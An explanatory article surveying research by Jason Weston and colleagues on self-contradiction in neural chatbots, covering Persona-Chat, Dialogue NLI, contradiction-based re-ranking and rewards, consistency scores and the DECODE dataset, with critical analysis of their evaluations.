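# Jason Weston's work on contradiction and consistency in dialogue models

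## Why early neural chatbots contradicted themselves

Jason Weston is a machine-learning researcher at Meta who, between 2018 and 2022, worked with colleagues there and at several universities on chatbots' persistent tendency to contradict themselves. In this research, a contradiction is a remark that conflicts with something the same speaker said earlier, or with the description of the character the speaker is playing. The researchers collected examples of contradictions, trained classifiers to detect them, and tried several ways of making chatbots produce fewer.

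The example used to introduce this problem in the literature predates Weston's papers on it. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015), two researchers at Google, trained a neural network on film subtitles and asked it questions. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?", then said it was a doctor when the next question was "what do you do?" Vinyals and Le thought this lack of a consistent personality was perhaps a worse drawback than the model's tendency to give short and sometimes unsatisfying answers.

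*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) begins from the same exchange and describes such slips as jarring even when they are rare. *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) gives fuller reasons for caring about them. People expect many of the same things from chatbots as from other people, so a self-contradiction breaks the flow of the conversation and makes users trust the bot less. It also strengthens the case of those who doubt that generative models could ever understand what they are saying. The paper also cites a rule from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, "Do not say what you believe to be false", which a speaker who asserts two incompatible things appears to break. Both papers base their arguments on the quality of conversation, not on AI safety.

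Weston's role varied by paper. Sean Welleck of New York University led the 2018 work, which introduced Dialogue NLI, a dataset of labelled sentence pairs, and Weston was the second of four authors. Yixin Nie of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill led the 2020 work, which introduced DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions in whole conversations. Weston was the last of five authors on that paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The notice for his December 2025 talk in Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) and Meta AI's profile page, *Jason Weston*, both list him as a Research Scientist at Facebook in New York and a Visiting Research Professor at New York University.

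### What next-utterance prediction rewards

The lawyer who became a doctor follows fairly directly from how the model learned. Vinyals and Le used a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads a message one word at a time, compresses it into a list of numbers, and then produces a reply one word at a time. If *X* is the message and *Y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) is the reply that a person actually gave, the network assigns that reply the probability

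*p*(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *X*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *X*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Training adjusts the network so that this probability rises across millions of message-and-reply pairs. The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, and lower is better. The subtitle model reached a perplexity of 17, which means that predicting each next word was about as hard as choosing among 17 equally likely words. By this measure, it was a clear improvement on an older kind of model, based on counts of short runs of words, which reached 28 on the same data.

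The formula does not refer to what the speaker said before. The subtitle model learned from 62 million sentences, treating each one as a message and the next as its reply. The subtitles did not mark who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that each new sentence came from a different character. As a result, no training example contained two statements that the model could recognise as coming from the same person, or required it to reconcile them.

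Suppose that in the films, lawyers answer "what is your job?" slightly more often than doctors do, and doctors answer "what do you do?" slightly more often than lawyers do. A model that picks the most likely word at each step will answer "lawyer" to the first question and "doctor" to the second, and both answers are good by the standard of its training objective. Vinyals and Le recognized that this objective covers only the next step of a conversation, whereas people talk to exchange information over a longer stretch, and that their model had no component to keep its answers consistent.

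*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) described the result as a "consensus response" of all the people in the training data. A network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation gave inconsistent answers about itself, though each was an ordinary thing for somebody on Twitter to say. It gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, depending on how the question was worded. It answered that it was born in Canada and that it grew up in Texas. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18, and its subject at college as psychology and then as English literature.

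Giving such a model the whole conversation instead of just the last message would help only indirectly. People seldom contradict themselves, so a good enough predictor could learn to be consistent. But the signal is weak, because the contradiction between "lawyer" and "doctor" depends on a single word, and the training objective gives that word no more weight than any other in the reply.

The fault also appeared outside neural networks. When Vinyals and Le put their questions to CleverBot, a popular chatbot they describe as rule-based, it said first that it worked in mental health and then that it had no job.

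As an early remedy, Li and colleagues gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned from that user's replies and used to generate every word. Users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors, so a model imitating someone who sounded British would be more likely to say that it lived in England, even if that person had never mentioned it. Perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2, and human judges found the replies more consistent. However, the vector summed up how a person wrote in numbers that were hard to interpret, so a designer who wanted a chatbot to be a vegetarian with two brothers had no obvious way to specify those facts.

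### Persona-Chat

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook, with Weston as last author, attributed chatbots' inconsistency to training on many dialogues with different speakers. They added that the models usually saw only the recent part of a conversation. They also blamed the lack of a good public dataset for small talk, and built one, Persona-Chat, in which each speaker's character is described in plain English.

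Crowdworkers first wrote 1,155 personas, each a list of at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each one a persona, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 utterances. Because people tend to repeat wording they can see, other workers rephrased every persona, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

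Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of chatbot on these conversations. A retrieval model, which they call a ranking model, picks its reply from a fixed set, in this case every utterance in the training data. A generative model writes a new reply word by word, as the subtitle model did. They tested each kind with and without a persona. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version, scored its consistency from 1 to 5, and guessed which of two personas it had been playing.

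| Speaker | Persona supplied | Consistency (1–5) | Persona correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | yes | 4.36 | 95% |
| Retrieval model | yes | 3.44 | 81% |
| Retrieval model | no | 3.36 | 59% |
| Generative model | yes | 3.14 | 72% |
| Generative model | no | 2.98 | 51% |

Partners could often recognise the chatbots' personas, so the personas plainly affected what the chatbots talked about. Their effect on consistency is much harder to see. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with access to a persona scored as more consistent, but the gains are 0.08 and 0.16 of a point, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3. With 100 conversations per model, chance could easily produce differences of that size. The choice of training data mattered far more, since a model trained on Twitter scored 1.95.

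The transcripts contain contradictions that the averages don't show. One retrieval model had "I have two cats" in its persona but said in its first reply that it had no pets. A generative model without a persona said it was allergic to pets, then in its next reply mentioned a cat that had stayed with it through three wives. When its partner pointed this out, the model went back to saying it had no animals.

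Why would a chatbot with the right facts in front of it still get them wrong? The design of the retrieval model suggests an answer. It represents the conversation so far as a vector *q* and each persona sentence as a vector *p*ᵢ, and blends the two:

*q*⁺ = *q* + Σ *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where the weight *s*ᵢ is larger for persona sentences that resemble the conversation. In the simpler of the two versions that the researchers built, the model then picks the candidate reply whose vector lies closest to *q*⁺. Closeness of this kind depends heavily on shared subject matter. "I do not have pets" and "I have two cats" are both about keeping animals, so a persona sentence about cats can pull the denial up the ranking. The stock of candidates adds to the trouble, because every one of them came from a person playing some character, usually a different one, and carries that character's facts with it.

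Tests with reworded personas also suggest that personas helped mostly through word matching. The researchers measured how often a model could pick the human's actual reply from 20 candidates. The best retrieval model did so 35% of the time without a persona, 51% with the original persona, and 35% with the reworded one. The test also did little to discourage contradictions. Its 19 wrong candidates were random lines from other conversations, and choosing a contradictory line lowered a model's score no more than choosing an irrelevant one.

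Later chatbots were far larger and more fluent. By 2020 Facebook's BlenderBot came in versions with up to 9.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Nie and colleagues observed that scaling up had not eliminated the problem in chatbots of that time, and cited BlenderBot as evidence. They also complained that researchers had often reported better scores on automatic measures of text generation, but that nobody had developed a generally applicable way to tell whether a chatbot had become more consistent. This complaint applies to all the work described so far. Researchers needed a way to recognise contradictions before they could reliably reduce them.

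### Natural language inference and re-ranking

Natural language inference (NLI), an existing task from a neighbouring field, looked suitable. In NLI, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In examples from Welleck and colleagues, a speaker's statement that music helps them focus for their chess tournaments *entails* "i like to play chess". "My vehicle is older model car" is *neutral* towards "i have pets", because the truth of one doesn't depend on the other. "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" *contradicts* the same speaker's statement that they like to cook with food from their garden.

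Natural language inference (NLI) fits dialogue closely. If the premise is something the chatbot has already said, or a line of its persona, and the hypothesis is the reply it is about to give, a label of "contradiction" warns that the reply is inconsistent. Similarity scores don't capture this, but an NLI model has to distinguish "I have a dog" from "I do not have a dog" even though the two share nearly all their words. Large training sets existed, and good models labelled about 88% of pairs correctly on one of the standard ones. Researchers had long hoped that skill at NLI would help with other language tasks, but Welleck and colleagues noted that few had tried using an NLI model for them.

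Welleck and colleagues needed a broader definition of contradiction than the logical one. They counted two statements as contradictory if logic rules out both being true, or if one person would be unlikely to make both. For example, a person can be both a lawyer and a doctor, but is unlikely to claim to be both. They also assumed that every contradiction lies between two sentences, and did not cover those that emerge only from three or more.

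An NLI model can only judge replies, so it needs some way of influencing the chatbot. The simplest is re-ranking: the chatbot proposes several replies with a score for each, a second model adjusts the scores, and the chatbot gives the reply that comes out on top. The technique was already in use against a different fault. To keep their chatbot from falling back on "I don't know", Li and colleagues had it draw up a list of candidate replies and re-scored each one as

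log *p*(*R* | *M*, *v*) + λ log *p*(*M* | *R*) + γ|*R*|.

Here *R* is the reply, *M* the message, *v* the speaker's vector and |*R*| the length of the reply, while λ and γ set the weights of the last two terms. The middle term measures how well the message can be guessed from the reply, so a stock phrase that would suit almost any message scores low. Re-ranking for consistency replaces this term with a penalty for contradiction. It is easy to try because it leaves the chatbot unchanged, but it cannot help when every candidate reply contradicts what came before.

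Much also depends on the quality of the detector, which is usually measured by precision, the share of its flags that are right, and recall, the share of real contradictions that it flags. If a chatbot makes 1,000 remarks, 40 of them contradictions, and a detector flags 100 remarks, 30 of them correctly, the detector has a recall of 75% and a precision of 30%. This may be tolerable for re-ranking, because a false alarm does little harm if the next reply on the list is nearly as good. But someone using the same detector to count the chatbot's contradictions would get 100 instead of 40.

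A more immediate problem was that the sentences in existing NLI datasets came from sources such as image captions and synthetic templates. A model trained on descriptions of photographs learns little about how people talk about their jobs and pets, so Welleck and colleagues returned to Persona-Chat for sentences that people had written in conversation.

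## Dialogue Natural Language Inference: sentence pairs and re-ranking

Welleck and colleagues presented Dialogue NLI at a computational linguistics conference in Florence in July 2019. Each of its sentence pairs, drawn from Persona-Chat, has one of the three NLI labels. "Contradiction" has the broad sense introduced above, so looking forward to this weekend's basketball game contradicts disliking sporting events, even though someone might make an exception for one game.

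Assuming that every contradiction lies between two sentences simplifies the detector's task but makes it miss some contradictions. Suppose a chatbot says "I only have one pet", then "my cat is asleep", then "my dog needs a walk". Any two of these remarks could be true together, but not all three. Checking pairs also ignores the surrounding conversation, so two statements can appear contradictory when they could both be true in context. Kim, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied such statements about a speaker in *Commonsense-augmented Memory Construction and Management in Long-term Conversations*.

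### From facts to labels

Welleck and colleagues had people reduce sentences to facts, then used rules to derive labels for 300,000 sentence pairs from those facts. Crowdworkers labeled each of 10,832 persona sentences with a triple made up of two entities and the relation between them. For example, "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). The workers chose the relation from a fixed list that covered topics such as pets, jobs, family and musical tastes.

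Software then matched remarks from the conversations to these triples. For each persona sentence, it searched everything said by speakers who had that sentence in their persona. It gave a remark the sentence's triple if the remark contained the triple's last term, here "dog", or was worded very similarly to the sentence. This method catches "No, but my dog sometimes does", which reveals the fact only indirectly, but it would also catch a dog owner asking "what is your dog called?", which does not reveal the fact.

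Once the sentences had triples, seven rules determined the label for each pair. The last column of the table gives the share of test pairs whose label human annotators later confirmed.

| Rule | Label | Example pair | Training pairs | Labels upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same triple | Entailment | "i am from italy. i love the early mornings." / "i like getting up bright and early." | 100,000 | 80% |
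| Remark with no triple | Neutral | "how are you today?" / "i drink espresso." | 50,000 | 76% |
| Two facts from one persona | Neutral | "i lift weights every chance i get." / "i work in a warehouse driving a forklift." | 30,000 | 73% |
| Unrelated relations | Neutral | "my vehicle is older model car." / "i have pets." | 20,000 | 65% |
| Relation swap | Contradiction | "i am heavy into fitness although i am rather large." / "i do not like exercise or physical activity." | 21,716 | 68% |
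| Entity swap | Contradiction | "height is missing from my stature." / "i am 7 foot tall." | 78,394 | 67% |
| Number swap | Contradiction | "i have two part time jobs." / "i have 7 part time jobs." | 10,000 | 88% |

A relation swap pairs liking something with disliking it, or having something with not having it. An entity swap keeps the relation but changes the entity, such as living in Hawaii and living in New York. For number swaps, software replaced a number in a real sentence with a random one. The dataset has 310,110 training pairs, 16,500 validation pairs and 16,500 test pairs.

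### How reliable the labels are

To check the rules, Welleck and colleagues had three annotators label every test pair, and kept a pair only if at least two agreed with the label the rules gave it. Of the 16,500 pairs, 12,376 (75%) passed. The rate was slightly lower for contradictions, at 4,041 of 5,700 (71%).

Entity swaps account for most of the contradictions, and annotators rejected a third of them. One reason may be that the rule applied to previous jobs as well as current ones. Two different current jobs do look odd, but the rule also treats "I used to be a teacher" and "I used to be a nurse" as a contradiction, although many people have held both jobs. The same rules produced the training pairs, which annotators did not check. If those pairs are about as good as the test pairs, roughly a quarter of them have a label that most annotators would not support.

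Detectors nevertheless learned the task well. The best one in the paper, a neural network called ESIM that compares two sentences word by word, labelled 92.45% of the checked pairs correctly. Another network, InferSent, scored 89.96% when trained on Dialogue NLI but only 47.03% when trained on an existing NLI dataset of image captions. That is lower than the 51.52% it scored when trained on Dialogue NLI but shown only the second sentence of each pair. Welleck and colleagues attributed the caption-trained network's low score to the difference between captions and conversation, which was their reason for building Dialogue NLI.

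Crowdworkers asked to invent a contradiction tend to use telltale words, and a model can exploit these without comparing the sentences. On the image-caption dataset, models that saw only one sentence had reached 69% accuracy. Labels are harder to guess this way on Dialogue NLI, where a model that saw only the second sentence reached 51.52%, but that is still well above the 35% it would get by always choosing the most common label.

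ESIM scored 88.20% on the full test set, which includes the pairs that annotators rejected. Together with its score on the checked pairs, this implies that it reproduced the rules' label on about 75% of the 4,124 rejected pairs, so it had also learned many of the rules' mistakes. Later detectors have scored higher. For example, the one in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* (2024) scored 93.3% on the test set. If that figure includes the rejected pairs, some of the improvement may come from imitating the rules more closely rather than from detecting contradictions better.

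ESIM's errors on the checked pairs often involved simple inferences from general knowledge. It labeled "canines make me shake with fear" as entailing "i love dogs but hate cats", and it failed to detect the contradiction between eating only vegan food and eating ham. Its accuracy was lowest on relation swaps, at about 80%, compared with more than 92% on entity swaps and 96% on number swaps.

### The re-ranking formula

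Welleck and colleagues attached ESIM to the retrieval model that had performed best on Persona-Chat. The chatbot scores each candidate reply, and the detector compares each candidate with every line of the persona. The new score is

*s*ᵢ′ = *s*ᵢ − λ(*s*₁ − *s*ₖ)*c*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the chatbot's score for candidate *i*, and *s*₁ and *s*ₖ are its scores for the candidates it ranked first and *k*-th. The contradiction score *c*ᵢ is zero if the detector finds no conflict with the persona. Otherwise it is the detector's confidence, between 0 and 1, in the clearest conflict it found. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 switches it off. Multiplying by the gap *s*₁ − *s*ₖ keeps the penalty in proportion to the chatbot's own scores, which have no natural scale.

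If the top candidate contradicts the persona with confidence 1 and λ = 1, its new score is *s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) = *s*ₖ, the score of the *k*-th candidate.

In the paper's example, the chatbot's persona includes "i love country music" and a liking for a country singer. Welleck and colleagues list its five favourite replies at one point in a conversation about music:

| Candidate reply | Original score | New score (λ = 1, *k* = 5) |
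|---|---|---|
| "yes. i do not like country though." | 0.261 | 0.142 |
| "i hate country music. you?" | 0.203 | 0.084 |
| "do you like country music?" | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| "i really like country. do you have any pets?" | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| "cool, what is your favorite type of music? mine is country." | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The detector flagged the first two with confidence close to 1, so the new scores treat it as 1. Each loses 0.261 − 0.142 = 0.119, and "do you like country music?" moves to the top. The experiments used *k* = 10, which makes the penalty at least as large and gives the same winner. The chatbot avoids contradicting its persona by asking a question, but it does not express its persona's love of country music.

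The method compares replies only with the persona, not with what the chatbot has already said, so a chatbot whose persona mentioned no job could still call itself a lawyer and then a doctor. Welleck and colleagues suggested checking earlier remarks as future work.

### Tests on prepared lists and with people

For an automatic test, the researchers collected points in Persona-Chat conversations where the human's next remark reflected a line of the persona, and sorted them into three sets called Haves, Likes and Attributes. At each point the chatbot had to choose from 31 candidates: the human's actual remark, ten that shared its triple, ten that contradicted it and ten chosen at random.

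| Top-ranked reply | Haves | Likes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the persona | 32.5% → 8.96% | 17.6% → 4.1% | 8.0% → 5.7% |
| Entails the persona | 55.2% → 74.6% | 77.9% → 90.6% | 87.5% → 88.6% |
| Is the human's own remark | 30.2% → 37.3% | 16.9% → 18.7% | 35.2% → 36.4% |

Re-ranking removed roughly three-quarters of the contradictions in Haves and Likes, and somewhat more than a quarter in Attributes. It also made the chatbot slightly better at finding the human's own remark, so the gain in consistency did not reduce relevance. Before re-ranking, the chatbot's contradiction rate in Haves was almost exactly the 32.3% expected from choosing at random among the 31 candidates. The chatbot was good at avoiding irrelevant replies, but much worse at telling "I have a dog" from "I have no dog".

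These results probably overstate how well the method works. Nearly a third of the candidates were contradictions, far more than a chatbot would normally have to choose from, so a detector had many to remove. The researchers also picked the contradictions using the same triples they had used to label the detector's training data. A detector that had learned the labelling rules, including their mistakes, would therefore do well on this test even if people disagreed with its judgements.

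The human test avoids both problems. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with the original chatbot and 100 with the re-ranked one, each lasting at least five or six turns. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the chatbot had represented its persona, and marked which of its remarks were consistent with the persona and which contradicted it or an earlier remark. Welleck and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically to account for some raters being harsher than others.

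| | Original | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1–5) | 2.21 ± 0.26 | 2.38 ± 0.26 |
| Share of remarks consistent | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Share of remarks contradictory | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |

All three measures improved, but the standard deviations after the ± signs are large. If the two estimates of the contradiction rate are independent, the difference between them is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 0.23 and 0.19. The human test is therefore compatible with either a useful improvement or none. Even if the improvement is real, people judged about one in six of the re-ranked chatbot's remarks to be contradictions.

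### Contradiction detectors as rewards

Re-ranking can only choose among replies that the chatbot already has. An obvious next step was to use the detector while training a generative model, so that the model would learn to write fewer contradictions. This is difficult because a network normally learns by tracing an error back through every step of a calculation, and the error can't be traced back through the step where the model picks a word. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished reply.

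Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) at the Harbin Institute of Technology used this approach in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*. Their detector, trained on Dialogue NLI, compared a generated reply with each line of the persona. The consistency reward was the detector's highest confidence in an entailment minus its highest confidence in a contradiction. A second classifier, trained to tell human replies from generated ones, supplied a reward for naturalness. The total reward was a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.4 for naturalness and 0.6 for consistency. To judge an unfinished reply, the system completed it in five ways and averaged the rewards.

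This method reduced the share of replies that contradicted the persona to 5.56%, compared with 9.00% for the best competing model. Song and colleagues counted the contradictions with a separate NLI model, because it would have been unfair to use the detector that had supplied the rewards. But the separate model was also trained on Dialogue NLI, so the two could easily make the same mistakes. Human judges rated most of the sampled replies neutral towards the persona, and the sample was too small to show a statistically significant difference in consistency.

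When the model was rewarded for consistency alone, without the naturalness reward, contradictions fell from 12.08% to 7.19%, but perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3 and the replies became more repetitive. With both rewards, the model produced fewer contradictions and better text.

Other papers used different sources for the reward. *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (2020) used an NLI model for one part of its reward, after comparing candidate models on Dialogue NLI. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used Dialogue NLI's labels directly as rewards, without a detector, after matching them back to the Persona-Chat conversations they came from. Humans annotated the triples, but rules produced the labels, so a model trained this way inherits the rules' errors. The paper nevertheless describes these rewards as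 human-annotated.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* that datasets like Dialogue NLI are small and expensive to extend. They trained their model for consistency on large general-purpose NLI datasets, accepting that these differ from conversation, a mismatch Dialogue NLI was meant to remove. More recently, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a large language model's judgement of persona consistency as its training signal. This judge agreed with human raters 77% of the time on average, while the raters agreed with each other 69% of the time.

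### Contradiction detectors as a score

The more lasting use of Dialogue NLI has been in evaluation. In 2019 Madotto and colleagues proposed a consistency score, often called the C score, which adds up an NLI model's verdicts on a reply *R* against each persona line *p*ᵢ:

C(*R*) = Σ NLI(*R*, *p*ᵢ),

where an entailment counts as 1, a neutral verdict as 0 and a contradiction as −1. Researchers still report it for much larger models. Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025), in *Score Before You Speak*, raised the average score of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, from 57.93% to 64.47% on Persona-Chat. Human ratings of their method, across samples from two datasets, improved as well, from 2.58 to 2.86 out of 3 for persona consistency.

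Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the formula does not specify the NLI model. *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* used a model trained on Dialogue NLI. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) used a model trained on general NLI data and then on Persona-Chat, which had an accuracy of 84.1%.

A more serious objection is that the sum can hide contradictions. A reply that entails three persona lines and contradicts a fourth scores 2, while a reply that entails one line and contradicts nothing scores 1. In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) had language models write conversations between characters whose personas contained only negative statements or only positive ones. With Ministral-8B, the negative characters had a higher C score than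 the positive ones (0.778 against 0.595), but also a higher proportion of contradictions (9.93% against 5.78%). Two of the other three models showed the same pattern. The negative characters talked about their personas more, so they produced more entailments and more contradictions. Measuring how often a chatbot contradicts itself therefore requires counting contradictions separately, as Jun and Lee did.

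Counting contradictions alone also has a weakness, as the country-music example suggests, because a chatbot can avoid them by saying very little. *PICon* (2026), a framework for interrogating chatbots that play a character, therefore takes the harmonic mean of the share of answers with real content and the share free of contradiction, which is low if either share is low. A chatbot that gave a real answer to one question in five and never contradicted itself would score 0.33, rather than the 1 it would get if only contradictions counted.

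Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, question whether a higher score is always better. A chatbot that keeps announcing its persona ("As a teacher, I...") is easy to recognise but does not talk like a person. They still use a detector trained on Dialogue NLI, now with an accuracy of 95.36%. Real contradictions are rare in human conversation and uncertain flags would outnumber them, so they count a contradiction only when the detector's confidence is at least 0.7. They compare each chatbot's results with those for the human conversations in Persona-Chat, and penalise it for scoring either above or below the human score.

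## DECODE: detecting contradictions in whole conversations

Dialogue NLI pairs isolated sentences about people's personas, but speakers can also contradict themselves in their advice and opinions. In one conversation from DECODE, short for "dialogue contradiction detection", a speaker hopes that the other will stay in touch with old friends, then soon says "You should forget about them and go on with your life." Nie and colleagues designed DECODE to include contradictions of this kind. A detector receives a whole conversation and must predict whether the last utterance contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. Ideally, it also identifies the earlier utterances involved.

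### Contradictions written to order

The researchers took parts of conversations from four existing datasets. Wizard of Wikipedia contains discussions of encyclopaedia topics, EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional experiences, ConvAI2 extends Persona-Chat, and Blended Skill Talk mixes all three styles. Crowdworkers continued each conversation by one or two utterances, so that the last utterance contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier, and marked the conflicting utterances. Each worker could write at most 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits.

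This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three more annotators checked about 6,300 of them. For validation and testing, the researchers kept the 4,121 (65%) on which all three agreed. In about 16% of the dialogues checked, at most one of the three saw a contradiction. The other 13,592 dialogues went into the training set, so it probably contains some doubtful examples.

The researchers then added an equal number of ordinary dialogues from the same datasets, with the same spread of lengths. Like the telltale words in the image-caption dataset, the final lines gave a detector a clue it could exploit, because those in the ordinary dialogues came from the original conversations while crowdworkers had written the contradictory ones specifically for the dataset.

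Three more test sets help show whether a detector relies on such clues. One, the human-bot set, contains 764 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself. The researchers told some of the workers to goad the bots into contradictions. In one conversation, the bot says "I am a stay at home mom," but when its partner asks how many children it has, it replies that it doesn't have any yet.

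The other two sets are altered versions of the main test set. One adds two unrelated utterances between the conflicting ones, which leaves the contradiction in place. The other removes the turns that the last utterance contradicts, so there is no longer a contradiction. In one example of a contradiction, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting, then says it sounds delicious.

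### Two ways to read a conversation

Nie and colleagues compared two kinds of detector, both built on RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had already trained on a large amount of text. The whole-dialogue detector joins all the earlier utterances into one text, with markers to show who is speaking, and compares this text with the last utterance:

*p* = *f*([*u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁], *u*ₙ),

where *p* is the estimated probability of a contradiction.

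The pairwise detector first collects the earlier utterances by the last speaker, which form a set *S*. It compares each of them separately with the last utterance, and takes the highest probability it finds:

*p* = max *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ), for *u*ᵢ in *S*.

The bot in the example above asked "What do you do for a living?" and said it was a stay-at-home mother before denying that it had children. Suppose the detector gives these two remarks probabilities of 0.02 and 0.90 of conflicting with the denial. The result is 0.90, above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags a contradiction. It can also identify the remark responsible.

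The table gives the accuracy of each detector. Guessing would score 50% on the main and human-bot tests.

| Detector | Training data | Main test | Human-bot test | Turns added | Contradicted turns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-dialogue | DECODE | 96.85% | 70.03% | 97.5% | 34.4% |
| Pairwise | DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole-dialogue | Dialogue NLI | 57.19% | 60.34% | – | – |
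| Pairwise | Dialogue NLI | 76.54% | 75.26% | – | – |

The last column shows why the whole-dialogue detector did so well on the main test. With the contradicted turns removed, the right answer was always "no contradiction", but this detector still flagged about two-thirds of the dialogues. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had learned superficial patterns in the training data, and the endings written to order are a likely source. Those patterns did not help on the human-bot test, where chatbots had written both the contradictory and the ordinary endings. The pairwise detector had the same problem to a lesser degree, flagging about a fifth of the dialogues after the contradicted turns were removed.

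In the 2021 published version of the paper, Nie and colleagues report that leaving out the other speaker's words did not greatly improve the whole-dialogue detector, which suggests that those words were not simply confusing it. The researchers present their result as a counterexample to some practitioners' belief that a standard language model would learn the structure of a conversation by itself.

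However, comparing remarks in pairs leaves out context. If a person asks "do you like dogs?" and the bot answers "yes", then later says it can't stand dogs, the pairwise detector can compare the later remark only with "yes". Like detectors trained on Dialogue NLI, it also misses contradictions that emerge only from three or more remarks.

DECODE was a better training set for this task than Dialogue NLI, which lowered the pairwise detector's accuracy by 17 points on the main test and 9 points on the human-bot test. The human-bot comparison is fairer, because crowdworkers wrote the main test's contradictions in the same way as DECODE's training examples. Training on general-purpose NLI data, which contains no conversations, gave accuracies of 77.40% and 73.17% on the two tests, so by this measure Dialogue NLI's focus on conversation brought little benefit.

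### When contradictions are rare

Half of the dialogues in the main and human-bot tests end in a contradiction. The original conversations behind the human-bot test were far less balanced, with 381 contradictory utterances among 8,933. Nie and colleagues ran the pairwise detector on everything the bots had said in them, and measured a recall of 74.28% and a precision of 23.94%. These figures imply:

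- 0.7428 × 381 ≈ 283 correct flags
- 283 ÷ 0.2394 ≈ 1,182 flags in total
- 1,182 − 283 ≈ 900 false flags.

About three in four flags were therefore false, even though the same detector was 84.69% accurate on the balanced test. It also missed 98 contradictions. Some of the false flags were probably on debatable remarks, because the 381 contradictions appear to include only those on which three annotators agreed. The detector flagged 74% of the remarks that all three annotators considered contradictory, 46% of those that two did, and 44% of those that one did.

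Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where users aren't trying to provoke contradictions. With half as many contradictions and the same error rates, the detector would make about 140 correct flags and still about 900 false ones, for a precision of 14%.

The detector was much better at comparing chatbots. For each type of bot, Nie and colleagues averaged the detector's probabilities over all the bot's utterances and compared the result with the share of utterances that people had judged contradictory. The correlation across bots was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The averages were well above the human rates, as the number of false alarms would suggest. But if false alarms are about equally common for every bot, they raise all the scores without changing the order. The detector could therefore help a developer choose the more consistent of two chatbots, though it might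 mislead if one had a style that set off more false alarms.

### Choosing replies and grading them

Nie and colleagues also used the pairwise detector to re-rank replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. The detector compared candidate replies with what the bot had already said, whereas Welleck and colleagues had compared them with the persona.

Two methods generated the candidate replies. Beam search builds several replies in parallel and keeps the most probable partial ones at each step, in this case ten. Top-*k* sampling picks each word at random from the *k* most probable, in this case 40, so repeated attempts give more varied replies. The table shows the share of final replies that contradicted the conversation, first according to the detector and then according to people.

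| Method | Detector's count | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% → 22.7% | 38.3% → 32.0% |
| Top-*k* sampling | 29.0% → 1.1% | 31.8% → 25.6% |

After re-ranking, the detector flagged almost none of the sampled replies as contradictory, but people still found contradictions in about a quarter of them. Before re-ranking, the detector and people had found contradictions at nearly the same rate.

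The automatic and human results differed because the same detector chose the replies and graded them. Re-ranking favours replies with a low contradiction score, which a reply can get either by being consistent or by containing a contradiction that the detector misses. With enough candidates, there will nearly always be one that the detector doesn't flag, and when it grades that reply it repeats any mistake it made in choosing it. Since it flagged only 1.1% of the final replies, it must have missed at least 95% of the contradictions that people found in them. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic figures are too optimistic for this reason. Only the human judgements show how much re-ranking helped, and they suggest that it removed about a fifth of the contradictions with sampling and a sixth with beam search.

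Beam search also gave the detector fewer distinct responses to choose from. Its ten candidates were often slight rewordings of one another, so when the first contradicted the conversation, most of the others did too.

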